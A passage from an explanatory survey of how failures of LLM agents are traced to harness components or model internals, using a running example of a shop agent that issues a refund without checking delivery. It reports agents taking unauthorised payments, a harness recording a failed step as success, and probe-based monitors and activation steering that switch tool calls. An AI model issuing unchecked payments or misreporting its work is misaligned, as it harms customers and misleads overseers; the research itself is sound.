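| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Alignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
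| Verification and termination | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

The refund could be classified as lost conversation history, because the summary dropped the delivery status, or as incomplete verification, because no step checked the parcel before the payment. Each label suggests a different place to look, but neither identifies a specific prompt or line of code.

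Some attribution methods use categories closer to design choices. *HarnessForge* (2026) uses a model to assign failures to the planning, action or memory module of a harness, with evidence from particular runs. In *Co-Harness* (2026), a model reads the failed run and the current configuration, then chooses one of six causes: an ambiguous prompt, a faulty tool schema, a missing skill, unsuitable middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), a memory overflow or an agent error. It must also name the setting to change, with its old and new values. For the refund, it might propose lowering the approval threshold from 200 euros to 100, which is precise enough to act on but could still be wrong.

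Any such method also needs a rule for cases where both the harness and the model contributed. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its judging model to treat a broken tool or a dropped instruction as a fault outside the model being judged, even if that model then handled it clumsily. This rule keeps investigators from blaming the model for every poor recovery, but it could also hide a learned habit that deserves attention, such as paying even when the delivery status is visibly missing.

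The most detailed evidence comes from HarnessFix, the repair system in Chen and colleagues' study of open-source agents. It links each step in the log to the earlier steps that supplied its information and to the code that allowed it. It then traces these links to particular files, prompts, tool schemas or settings, and where possible to a range of lines.

In one run, an agent had to request a payment in a simulated app. The app's documentation listed the recipient's email address as required, but the model left it out. The request failed, but the harness hid the error and recorded the step as a success. The code that decides whether a task is finished accepted that status, so the run ended without a payment request. Although the model made the first mistake, HarnessFix directed the repair to the harness code. The repaired code would show the error and require evidence of a payment request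 before ending the task.

To test these diagnoses, three annotators labelled 80 failed runs, 20 from each of four benchmarks. The table shows how often HarnessFix, running on GPT-5 mini, identified the right step and the right place in the harness.

| Information used | Right step | Right place in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Plus links that show where information came from | 70.0% | 65.0% |
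| Plus links that show why one step followed another | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Plus links to files, prompts and settings | 85.0% | 81.3% |

These numbers look much better than TraceElephant's, but the researchers selected only failures they attributed to the harness, so HarnessFix didn't have to recognise failures caused by the weights. The diagnoses were still useful for repairs. On one set of research questions, the repaired harness raised GPT-5 mini's score from 43.3% to 61.7%, compared with 51.1% when the system worked from summaries of the failed runs without a diagnosis. Repairs that changed only prompts raised the score to 50.6%, so many of the useful changes were in other parts of the harness.

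*DAAF* (2026) links a failure directly to a list of items developers can edit, such as versioned prompts or tools. It learns beforehand what happens when a developer replaces each item, so it can diagnose new failures without testing every candidate again. On phone-support tasks it had not seen, its first choice was right 80.7% of the time. Its repairs fixed 62.7% of failed runs and broke 3.2% of tasks that had previously worked.

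DAAF can only select from the items and replacements on its list. If the shop had registered its tool descriptions and permission rules but left out the instruction for summaries, DAAF could not identify that instruction as the cause. Replacements had an effect more often in combination (31.0% of cases) than alone (11.4%). A new summary instruction might therefore have no effect when the shop tests it alone but prevent refunds when the model also has a better description of `issue_refund`.

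## Testing which component changed the behaviour

The direct way to learn whether a new summary instruction prevents refunds is to run the pipeline with it and without it. As in a medical trial, the shop holds everything else fixed, changes one design choice, repeats the run many times with each version and compares how often the decision occurs. Let $d$ be the current design choices, $d'$ the same choices with one item changed, and $A$ the decision in question, here a refund without a lookup. The effect of the change is a difference of probabilities:

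$$\Delta = P(A \mid d') - P(A \mid d)$$

If unchecked refunds fall from 70% of runs to 50%, $\Delta$ is −0.20, a drop of 20 percentage points.

One replay of one run can't measure this. If the model pays in 70% of runs, even a useless edit would seem to cure the fault three times in ten. With $n$ runs of each version, and refund probabilities $p$ and $p'$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + p'(1-p')}{n}}.$$

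If the behaviour's rate falls from 70% to 50%, the margin of error on that 20-point drop is plus or minus 13 points with 100 runs per version and 5 points with 700. With five runs per version, it is about 60 points, so the shop could hardly tell a change that eliminated the behaviour from one that had no effect.

An agent may also recover simply because it gets a second attempt from the middle of a run. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for testing proposed corrections to single steps, therefore includes a placebo. It repeats the recorded actions up to step $t$, checks that every result matches the original byte for byte, and then substitutes a corrected action $a'$. The agent continues from there $k = 5$ times. The method does the same with the agent's own original action $a_t$ and subtracts:

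$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Y_i(t, a') - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Y_i(t, a_t)$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Shah (2026) uses the same logic in *Causal Agent Replay*. He changes one step, reruns the rest and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. His first example of a failure is an agent that issues a refund it should not have. Both methods identify a step because they change an action, whereas changing a design choice can point to something the shop can edit.

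Everything except the component being tested must stay as it was in the original run. By the time the shop investigates, the carrier may have corrected its records, so a live `lookup_order` could return something different. The shop therefore needs to replay the saved results and use a dummy `issue_refund` that pays nobody. Some old runs can't be reconstructed this closely, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how randomness and hidden state limit which archived runs are suitable for later tests.

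### Two changes that work only together

Suppose the shop considers two edits. One adds a line to the system prompt: "Never call a tool whose precondition is not met." The other adds a precondition to the description of `issue_refund`, namely that somebody has checked the delivery status. The shop runs all four combinations many times and gets these invented rates of unchecked refunds:

| | Old description | New description |
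|---|---|---|
| **Prompt line absent** | 70% | 64% |
| **Prompt line present** | 66% | 15% |

The prompt line alone does little, because the old description contains no precondition. The new description alone also does little, because the model treats the precondition as background information. Together they cut unchecked refunds by 55 points. If the separate effects simply added up, the cut would be 10 points. The remaining 45 points are the interaction:

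$$0.15 - 0.66 - 0.64 + 0.70 = -0.45$$

A shop that tested each edit alone and discarded those with small effects would have thrown away the repair.

How much of the 55 points is due to the prompt line depends on which edit the shop makes first. If it adds the line first, the line accounts for 4 points and the description for 51. If it adds the description first, the description accounts for 6 points and the line for 49. All four numbers are correct, because each measures the effect of an edit from a particular starting point. Nothing in the data makes one order the right one, so neither edit has a unique share of the credit, or of the blame when both are missing.

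The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, settles the matter by averaging over all orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ changes, let $v(S)$ be the total effect when the shop makes only the changes in $S$. The share of change $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With two changes, this is the mean of the effect when added first and the effect when added second:

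$$\phi_{\text{line}} = \frac{4 + 49}{2} = 26.5 \qquad \phi_{\text{description}} = \frac{6 + 51}{2} = 28.5$$

The shares add up to 55 points. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total effect, interchangeable changes get equal shares, a change that never has any effect gets nothing, and when two outcome measures are added, each change's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of each. These are reasonable conditions for dividing credit, but the result is a convention. A manager who read that the prompt line was "worth 26.5 points" might make only that edit, which would produce a change of only 4 points.

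The shop may also want to know whether the edits would have prevented Wednesday's refund in particular. Suppose each run would have a definite outcome with either version of the pipeline. Of 100 runs, 70 end in an unchecked refund with the old texts and 15 with both edits. Even if all 15 were among the original 70, the edits would have prevented the other 55. The probability that they would have prevented Wednesday's refund is therefore at least $55/70 \approx 79\%$ and could be 100%. For the prompt line alone, the same reasoning gives a range of 6% to 49%. Experiments can thus trace a single decision fairly well when the effect is large, but poorly when it is small.

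The number of combinations doubles with each added component. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take 102,400 runs. *AgentSHAP* (2025) instead estimates Shapley values for an agent's tools from a random sample of combinations, and Shah does the same for interacting steps.

With five components, Shapley values can still be calculated exactly. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning around a model with 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA questions, tool use had a Shapley value of 17.7 points and planning had −2.9. On 100 school mathematics problems, the best combination was tools, reasoning and reflection, which scored 43%. All five components together scored 24%, about the same as tools alone (22%). Planning had a negative value on both tests, but these results come from one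 small model and one implementation of planning.

### One sentence in a user's memory

Hagar applied the same logic to current commercial models. His framework, TRACE, runs experiments on an open-source harness called Pi. A researcher writes a complete baseline configuration and a set of conditions that each override part of it, such as the system prompt, the tools or the memory. TRACE runs every condition repeatedly in a fresh workspace and saves the full context before each model call. It also stops Pi from loading instruction files that happen to be on the researcher's computer, which could otherwise affect the experiment.

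He tested whether a stored fact about the user changes which sources a model cites. He used five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, a mock search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre, three from right-leaning ones, and one that advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. The model could open any of them. A hidden message before the question contained the stored fact, without instructions on how to use it.

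The experiment had ten conditions, one with no memory and nine with a memory. Three memories named a publisher the user likes to read, two gave the user's party, and two gave an occupation. One described a user who distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity. The last was a placebo about a houseplant. Six models answered each of the five questions ten times in each condition, which makes $6 \times 10 \times 5 \times 10 = 3{,}000$ trials. Hagar shuffled the order of the articles between repetitions and compared each answer with the same model's no-memory answer to the same question, with the articles in the same order.

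| Memory | What changed | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
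| Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts the media | Partisan balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts the media | Cites the misleading article anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

Partisan balance is the number of right-leaning sources among the first three minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of sources counted. The shift for a Republican user is equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. Neither the occupations nor the houseplant had a statistically clear effect. The houseplant result rules out the possibility that any memory at all disturbs the choice of sources.

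The memory affected the Claude and GPT models differently. The three Claude models cited 6.4 to 7.3 of the ten sources on average, so a preferred publisher was usually in the answer already, and the memory mostly moved it up the list. The three GPT models cited about three sources, so the memory often led them to include a publisher they would have left out. A right-leaning publisher appeared among GPT-6 Luna's first three sources in 8% of answers without the memory and 58% with it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share rose from 24% to 78%. The smallest effect, 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 with left-leaning publishers, could be due to chance.

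The change in how often models cited the misleading articles varied widely, so the average increase of 6.3 points doesn't describe any of them. Claude Opus 5.5 cited these articles in 24% of its answers without a memory and 54% with the memory about distrust. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 6% to 20% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 26% to 20%, but neither change was statistically clear. The three GPT models didn't cite them in any condition. A model can also cite an article to reject its claim, so a citation isn't necessarily an endorsement.

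Because the questions, search results and other instructions stayed fixed, the memory must have caused the differences that chance can't explain. The effects could be larger or smaller in a commercial product, where memories accumulate over many conversations and search results vary.

An unrelated sentence about a houseplant is a good enough placebo for a one-sentence memory, but longer additions need a closer match, because adding a plan to a prompt changes its length as well as its information. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared plans written in advance for particular customer-service tasks with the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. Over 265 matched comparisons, the real plans raised success by 7.2 points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The shuffled words did no detectable harm, so the gain probably came from the content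 of the plans. The gain was largest for DeepSeek Flash and Qwen and close to zero for Kimi, although Kimi had a similar starting score.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a checker, a model that reads the end of the conversation and accepts or rejects the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. But it ran after the agent had finished, so a rejection could leave earlier refunds in place. The checker would therefore show a strong effect in an experiment that counted accepted wrong results, but no effect in one that counted wrongful payments.

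### Planning, tools and context in coding agents

The most detailed tests of harness components involve coding agents, since a program can check whether the code works. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which they could change planning, tools and context management separately. They tested four models with public weights in 176 settings, using 500 real software bugs from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

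The planning component keeps a task list that the model updates and sees at every turn. The tool component provides separate functions for reading, editing and searching files instead of a bare command line. The table shows how many percentage points each component added to the success rate. Bold marks effects that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Model | Planning, software bugs | Planning, command line | Tools, software bugs | Tools, command line |
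|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | **+11.6** | +4.5 | **+15.0** | **+10.1** |
| Nemotron-3 120B | −2.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | −2.0 | −1.1 | **−3.6** | −5.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −0.4 | −2.3 | **+23.2** | −6.7 |

Planning raised the success rate of only the smallest model. It reduced the share of bug-fixing runs that this model ended before editing anything from 69% to 28%. For the two strongest models, planning cut the cost of fixing a bug by about 30%, mostly because they spent fewer turns rechecking finished edits. Their success rates barely changed, so a test that recorded only success would have missed the saving.

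The file tools helped the smallest model partly because it had learned to use them. When the harness offered only the command line, the model kept calling file tools that were no longer available, and 66% of its command-line runs ended after such a call. The failure depends on both the learned habit and the missing tools, as with the merged-tool schemas in the experiments on tool calling.

The label "tools" also covers the instructions that came with the separate functions, a rule that the model must read a file before editing it, and automatic checks after some edits. Fan and colleagues therefore interpret the result as the effect of the whole package. Attributing it to the automatic checks alone would require another experiment.

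The effect of context management depended on the length of the context window. With room for 32,000 tokens, removing or summarising old material raised the success rate on software bugs by an average of 35.7 points. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 points. Most of the benefit came from runs that would otherwise have ended because the window was full. A mechanism that let the model fetch back deleted tool results had no consistent effect because, according to the execution logs, the model never used it in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it.

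*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a minimal harness and added components one at a time, then all together, on 200 tasks that require writing a whole program from scratch. It found that context compression did harm.

| Added to the minimal harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Sub-agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
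| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components | +7.4 | +6.2 |

If their effects were independent, the file tools and specialised sub-agents would together add 10.5 points for Qwen3.7-Max, but the full harness added only 7.4. The full harness also contained compression, general-purpose sub-agents, planning and written skills, so the table can't show which of them reduced the gain. Hu and colleagues think compression removed requirements that the agent needed later. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other study, where runs with short context windows stopped altogether without compression. Whether compression helps depends on what would happen without it.

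Researchers can also start with a complete harness and remove parts. Qian and colleagues did this with the harnesses that GPT-5.6-Sol had written for three weaker models. They froze the harnesses and reran 292 tasks about discovering scientific laws without the controller, the code that might order the experiments, track progress or manage the final answer. Gemini-3.6-Flash's score fell 13.4 points, from 68.8% to 55.5%, while Qwen-Flash's fell 4.8 and GPT-OSS-120B's fell 1.0. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero only for Gemini. Removing memory and context organisation together lowered two scores and raised one, but chance could explain all three changes.

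These numbers don't show that Gemini needs a controller more than the other models do. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote different controllers for different models, so Gemini may have had a more useful one. The comparison also used the full harness's score from its original run. Rerunning the full harness unchanged would have served as a placebo, as in *ReplayRCA*, and shown how much the score varies between runs.

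Adding a component and removing it can have effects of very different sizes. In the shop's example, adding the prompt line to the old pipeline lowers the rate of unchecked refunds by 4 points, while removing it from the repaired pipeline raises the rate by 49. The shop can use removal tests to find which parts it must keep and addition tests to decide which part to try first.

### One model in two harnesses

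Swapping a whole harness produces the largest differences in behaviour, but it gives the least information about what caused them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and offers both harnesses. The Standard run cost $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run cost $19,000. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

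The model was the same in both tests, so different weights can't explain the 37.2-point difference. More reasoning doesn't explain it either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with its reasoning effort set to none still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also says that the 99.9% score circulated next to the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison, which TNW had also published, changes both the model and the harness, so it can't measure how much the model improved.

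OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for the older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings are retained reasoning and compaction, and switching both on together measures their combined effect. As with the shop's two edits, one would need to test each setting without the other to find out whether either would do little alone.

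The higher-scoring harness is also harder to investigate. It preserves reasoning that ARC Prize describes as "opaque", so someone reading the log can't see part of what influences the model's next move. Notes that the model writes for itself are readable, though they may leave something out.

A different harness can also change how long a model keeps working. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in three harnesses on 25 tasks that involve improving a working program for hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in one harness and 0.64 in another, whose prompt told the model to keep optimising and not to submit at the first success. The better harness cost $2.05 per attempt and the other $0.40, so part of the apparent effect of the harness on Kimi may be the effect of spending five times as much. GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 in the cheaper harness, the highest of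 the four models there. The more expensive harness didn't help it, as it scored 0.03 lower there than in the third harness, the benchmark's default.

### Closed products, changing models and cost

The shop can run these experiments because it controls its own harness. Someone who uses a commercial assistant usually can't see or edit the full system prompt, the stored memories or the rules that select them. TRACE doesn't solve this, because Pi is a different harness from Claude Code or ChatGPT. An outsider could still create two accounts that differ in one stated preference and compare the answers. That would show whether the preference affects the answers, but not whether it does so through the memory store, a search query or a ranking step.

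The model may also change during the experiment. If the shop tests the old tool description on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, any effect of the update will look like an effect of the new description. Hagar recommends running the conditions in random order, so that an update affects all of them about equally. TRACE also records the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports. Neither precaution helps if the provider has withdrawn the model that issued Wednesday's refund. The shop can then test only a successor, which may never have behaved that way.

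Cost limits how many components anyone can test. Fan and colleagues ran each of the 500 bugs once per setting. With Nemotron-3 550B, a single setting cost about $1,165 at their listed average of $2.33 per task. They relied on the number of tasks to even out chance, which works for an average over many tasks but not for explaining one decision in one context.

Rare decisions take the most runs to test. Suppose unchecked refunds occur in one run out of 1,000 and a new prompt halves the rate. The shop would need about 47,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It could instead replay only contexts in which the model is likely to go wrong, such as Wednesday's complaint with the incomplete summary. This would take far fewer runs, but the measured effect would apply only to those contexts.

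Even a precise result may not hold for a different model. Planning helped one model in the coding tests but did not make three others more successful, and a memory about media distrust more than doubled one model's misleading citations but did not affect another's. If the shop replaces its model, it can't assume that the prompt line and the new description will still work together. It has to keep the saved contexts and run all four combinations again.

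## What a model's internal activations show about a decision

Experiments on prompts and harnesses change a model's input and measure its output, so they can trace a refund to a sentence in a tool description, but they don't show how the model used that sentence. Anyone who has the model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and change them during a run. The shop can't do this with a commercial model it uses over the internet. The experiments below all use models with public weights, most of them small.

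### Layers, directions and features

A model processes its context in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer reads these lists and adds to their values. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final token of the prompt determines the probability of each possible first token of the answer.

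A direction is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. If $\hat{u}$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is a hidden state, the position of the state along that direction is

$$s = h \cdot \hat{u}.$$

A feature is a direction that becomes active on a recognisable kind of text, such as text about passwords. Researchers usually find features by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

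Probes, the simple classifiers used to locate failing steps in logs, can show that a model's hidden state contains a particular piece of information. To test whether the rest of the computation uses that information, researchers can use activation patching, in which they copy activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes.

### One verb that switches a tool call on

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used patching to find where a model decides whether to call a tool. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and switched off its reasoning mode. In this setting the decision depends on whether the marker that opens a tool call is the most probable first token.

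A prompt that offers tools contains hundreds of tokens, and any of them might affect whether the model calls a tool. The researchers found that changing a single verb could be enough. When they gave the model a tool for writing files and asked it to "write" the body of a function, it called the tool. When they replaced "write" with "discuss" in the same prompt, it answered in text. They built 500 pairs of coding prompts from five action verbs, such as "save" and "build", and five analysis verbs, such as "explore" and "review". They kept only pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool.

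The researchers then ran the analysis prompts again, each time replacing the hidden state at one layer and one token with the state from the matching action prompt. The replacement had its effect at the verb in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24, replacing the state at the last token made the model call the tool for all 200 pairs they had set aside for testing.

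To see whether something simpler than the full state would do, they averaged the difference between the two states over the other 300 pairs:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{action}} - h_i^{\text{analysis}}\right)$$

Adding this tool-call vector at layer 24 raised the tool-call rate on analysis prompts from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on action prompts from 100% to 0%, with the text unchanged in both cases. In a related control, adding a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, and subtracting one left 97.7% of the calls in place.

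The perfect scores are partly due to the choice of pairs, since the researchers had discarded every prompt on which the verb made no difference. Results on other kinds of prompt are more informative. The vector also worked in both directions on all test prompts about web searches, database queries and emails, once the researchers had adjusted its length for each subject. They also tried 160 requests that had led to a call without an instruction to act, such as questions beginning "Is it true that", and subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of those calls.

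### Weaker effects in long conversations

Gong and colleagues also applied the vector in the middle of customer-service runs from τ²-Bench, which simulates the customers. The contexts were about 5,400 to 15,700 tokens long and offered 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it induced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. With a random vector, these rates were 1.5% and 0%.

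They repeated the whole analysis on six more models, estimating a separate vector for each. In the paired tests, replacing the full state produced calls on 93.5% to 100% of the analysis prompts. The results in long conversations varied much more.

| Model | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
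| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

The 7.5% for Qwen3.5-4B is especially low given that its vector came from phone-support conversations, the same subject as the test. Such failures may occur because adding a vector of fixed length has too little effect when a long history favours a text answer. The researchers didn't adjust the vector's length in these runs, although they had for the other subjects.

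The control results are also less clear-cut for some models than for Qwen3-8B. In the test on requests without an action verb, a random vector one and a half times as long as the tool-call vector suppressed 73.8% of the calls by Qwen3.5-9B. The tool-call vector suppressed all of them, so its direction still mattered, but a large change to the activations in almost any direction seems to disturb that model's tool calls.

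The experiments are good evidence that these models have a state that can switch tool calls on and off, and that the same direction works for quite different requests. They don't test whether the induced calls were sensible, so a call that named the wrong tool or contained useless arguments could still count as a success.

### The part of the prompt that sets the default

If the vector controls the call, something in the prompt must put the model on one side or the other. Gong and colleagues split the fixed part of the prompt into role instructions, the tool schema and a format template, which tells the model how to write a tool call. They removed parts and measured the probability of a call on 200 coding tasks. Neutral requests used verbs such as "handle" or "consider", which suggest neither action nor analysis.

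| Parts present | Neutral request | Analysis request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role text, schema and template | 0.849 | 0.004 | 0.845 |
| Role text and schema | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Role text and template | 0.952 | 0.411 | 0.541 |
| Role text, filler as long as the schema, and template | 0.731 | 0.155 | 0.576 |
| Template only | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The format template sets the model's default. The model almost never starts a call without the template, and almost always starts one when given only the template, even though no tool is available. However, the experiment counts only the marker, so it would miss any request that a model might make in some other way because it had not been told the format.

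It is harder to tell what makes the default depend on the request. Gong and colleagues credit the tool schema, and its content clearly helps, because filler of the same length leaves a smaller difference between the requests. But adding the role text to the template, without any schema, increases the difference from 0.005 to 0.541. Adding the schema then increases it to 0.845. As with the shop's two edits, the credit each part gets depends on the order in which one adds them, and the table lacks a row needed to divide that credit, with the template and schema but no role text.

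Part of the schema's apparent effect also comes from its length. On analysis requests, the probability of a call is 0.411 with no schema, 0.155 with filler, and 0.004 with the real schema.

These results trace the model's tendency to call the tool back to particular pieces of text. The template in the experiment comes from the standard chat format for Qwen models, so a developer who only adds a tool would inherit a strong default that they didn't write. The default also depends on the message containing a task. With the complete prompt, greetings and unrelated questions never led to a call, while a coding task with no verb led to one 32.3% of the time.

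A verb's effect also depends on which tool the model has. "Review" led to a tool call in 4% of cases when the model had a tool for writing files, but in 100% when it had a tool for submitting reviews. With the same change of tool, "write" fell from 100% to 34%. In the shop's case, a complaint about a missing parcel might lead to a tool call largely because a refund tool is available.

### A lean that may come from the weights

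In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the tendency to call tools unnecessarily to the model itself. They tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on a benchmark that includes requests where no tool call is appropriate. The models were good at calling a tool when they should and much worse at refraining when they shouldn't. In one example, a request to a music service lacked the song's name, and the model called the tool instead of asking for the name.

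With sparse autoencoders, they found features that were more active before calls and others that were more active before the model asked for missing information. They let $m$ be the average activation of the first group minus that of the second and fitted the model's behaviour to

$$P(\text{call} \mid m) = \sigma(\beta m + \beta_0).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is the effect of the features. If only the balance between the features mattered, $\beta_0$ would be 0 and the model would be undecided at $m = 0$. With the invented values $\beta = 2$ and $\beta_0 = 1$, the probability of a call at $m = 0$ is about 0.73, and the model is undecided at $m = -0.5$. All six models were biased toward making a call in this way. Shifting the activations to cancel the bias raised accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 points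 in five of the models, with little loss on requests that needed one.

The intervention shows that these features influence the decision. It is weaker evidence of a bias that the features don't explain, because the zero point of $m$ depends on which features the researchers chose and on weighting them equally, even though a feature in one group might affect the output more than a feature in the other. The word "intrinsic" in the paper's title may also be too strong, because Shi and colleagues estimated the bias on prompts from one benchmark, and the component table suggests that a format template could supply much of such a bias. To attribute it to the model's weights, they would have to show that it persists when the fixed text changes.

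### What a probe can read

A hidden state can contain information about a decision without that information affecting the decision. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained two probes to warn an operator before an agent acts. One predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and the other predicts whether the call would be low, medium or high risk. Both probes use sparse features computed from the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B over the last 32 tokens before each step.

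The probe for needed calls was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. A probe on the raw activations was more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0%, but the researchers prefer the first because an auditor can look up which features led to a warning.

The risk probe classified 90.3% of GPT-OSS's tool calls correctly, but 876 of the 987 calls in the test were low-risk, so labelling every call low-risk would have been correct 88.8% of the time. The probe correctly identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and 24 of the 42 medium-risk ones. When the researchers applied it to another benchmark without retraining, its output matched the assigned risk level less than half the time.

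In a separate replay, GPT-OSS skipped about a third of the tool calls it should have made, and the probe flagged roughly three quarters of those omissions. The probe may have detected the need for a tool from information about the request, even if the model never did. It was trained on labels for what the task required, and the activations necessarily contain a good deal of information about the task. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model recognised the need for a tool and failed to act on it.

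Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged the hidden states from two or three example requests for each tool, then matched new requests to the nearest average. This identified the right tool fairly well, but so did a separate text-comparison model that saw only the user's request. A label that can be read from hidden states may therefore reflect the subject of the request more than any preparation for a call.

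Acting on the reading can also lower task success. On 20 airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the tool that each of five models had chosen with the one their method read from the model's hidden state. The change in success ranged from −30 to +5 points.

A probe may also predict a decision before the model has formed the state that controls it. Gong and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, a probe at the last token could tell action requests from analysis requests by layer 1. The difference along the tool-call vector stayed near zero for the first fifteen layers and grew sharply only between layers 20 and 23. A probe at layer 1 would have predicted the tool call well in these pairs because it could detect the verb.

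When Tatsat and Shater deleted the ten most important features from the probe's input, four of ten predictions for GPT-OSS flipped. They point out that this shows what their monitor relies on, and that finding what causes the model's own call would require changing activations while the model generates its answer.

A warning can be useful without a causal explanation. If high scores usually come before bad refunds, the shop can hold those payments for an employee to review, but it needs an intervention to find out what to repair.

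### Changing the state to change the decision

Wu and colleagues made such an intervention by taking the difference between the averages for two tools and adding 0.7 times that difference to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 combinations. Without the change, the models named that tool in at most 1% of cases, and random vectors switched the call in at most three of the 210.

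The main test of the method changed only the last layer, which affects just the first token of the answer, so it couldn't switch between `get_weather` and `get_news`, which both begin with `get`. The method also failed on near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`. When it did work, the new call sometimes made little sense. For example, one steered model was given a request to translate "hello" into French and called a music tool to find a song named "hello".

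At the last layer, a vector could switch the model's tool call just by raising the score of a tool's name, which would not show how the model chose. To test this, Wu and colleagues built a second vector designed only to raise that score. It switched at least as many calls as the original at the last layer, but fewer in the middle layers. Part of the choice therefore forms before the model turns it into a name.

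They also took the natural difference between two requests and copied only the part along their vector from one run into another. This had 30% to 84% of the effect of copying the whole difference, depending on the model and layer. The vector is therefore part of the mechanism in these models, but other parts of the state contribute too.

Even when an intervention changes a model's decision as intended, it doesn't show what caused the original error. Li and Li audited interventions on the choice among the four options they distinguish, which include calling a tool and declining. When a classifier detected a likely error from the model's activations, the system shifted the activations towards the correct option. For Phi-3.5-mini, this produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions.

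| Decisions that the classifier singled out | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong, became correct | 107 |
| Wrong, changed to another wrong option | 46 |
| Wrong, stayed the same | 47 |
| Correct, became wrong | 52 |
| Correct, stayed correct | 41 |

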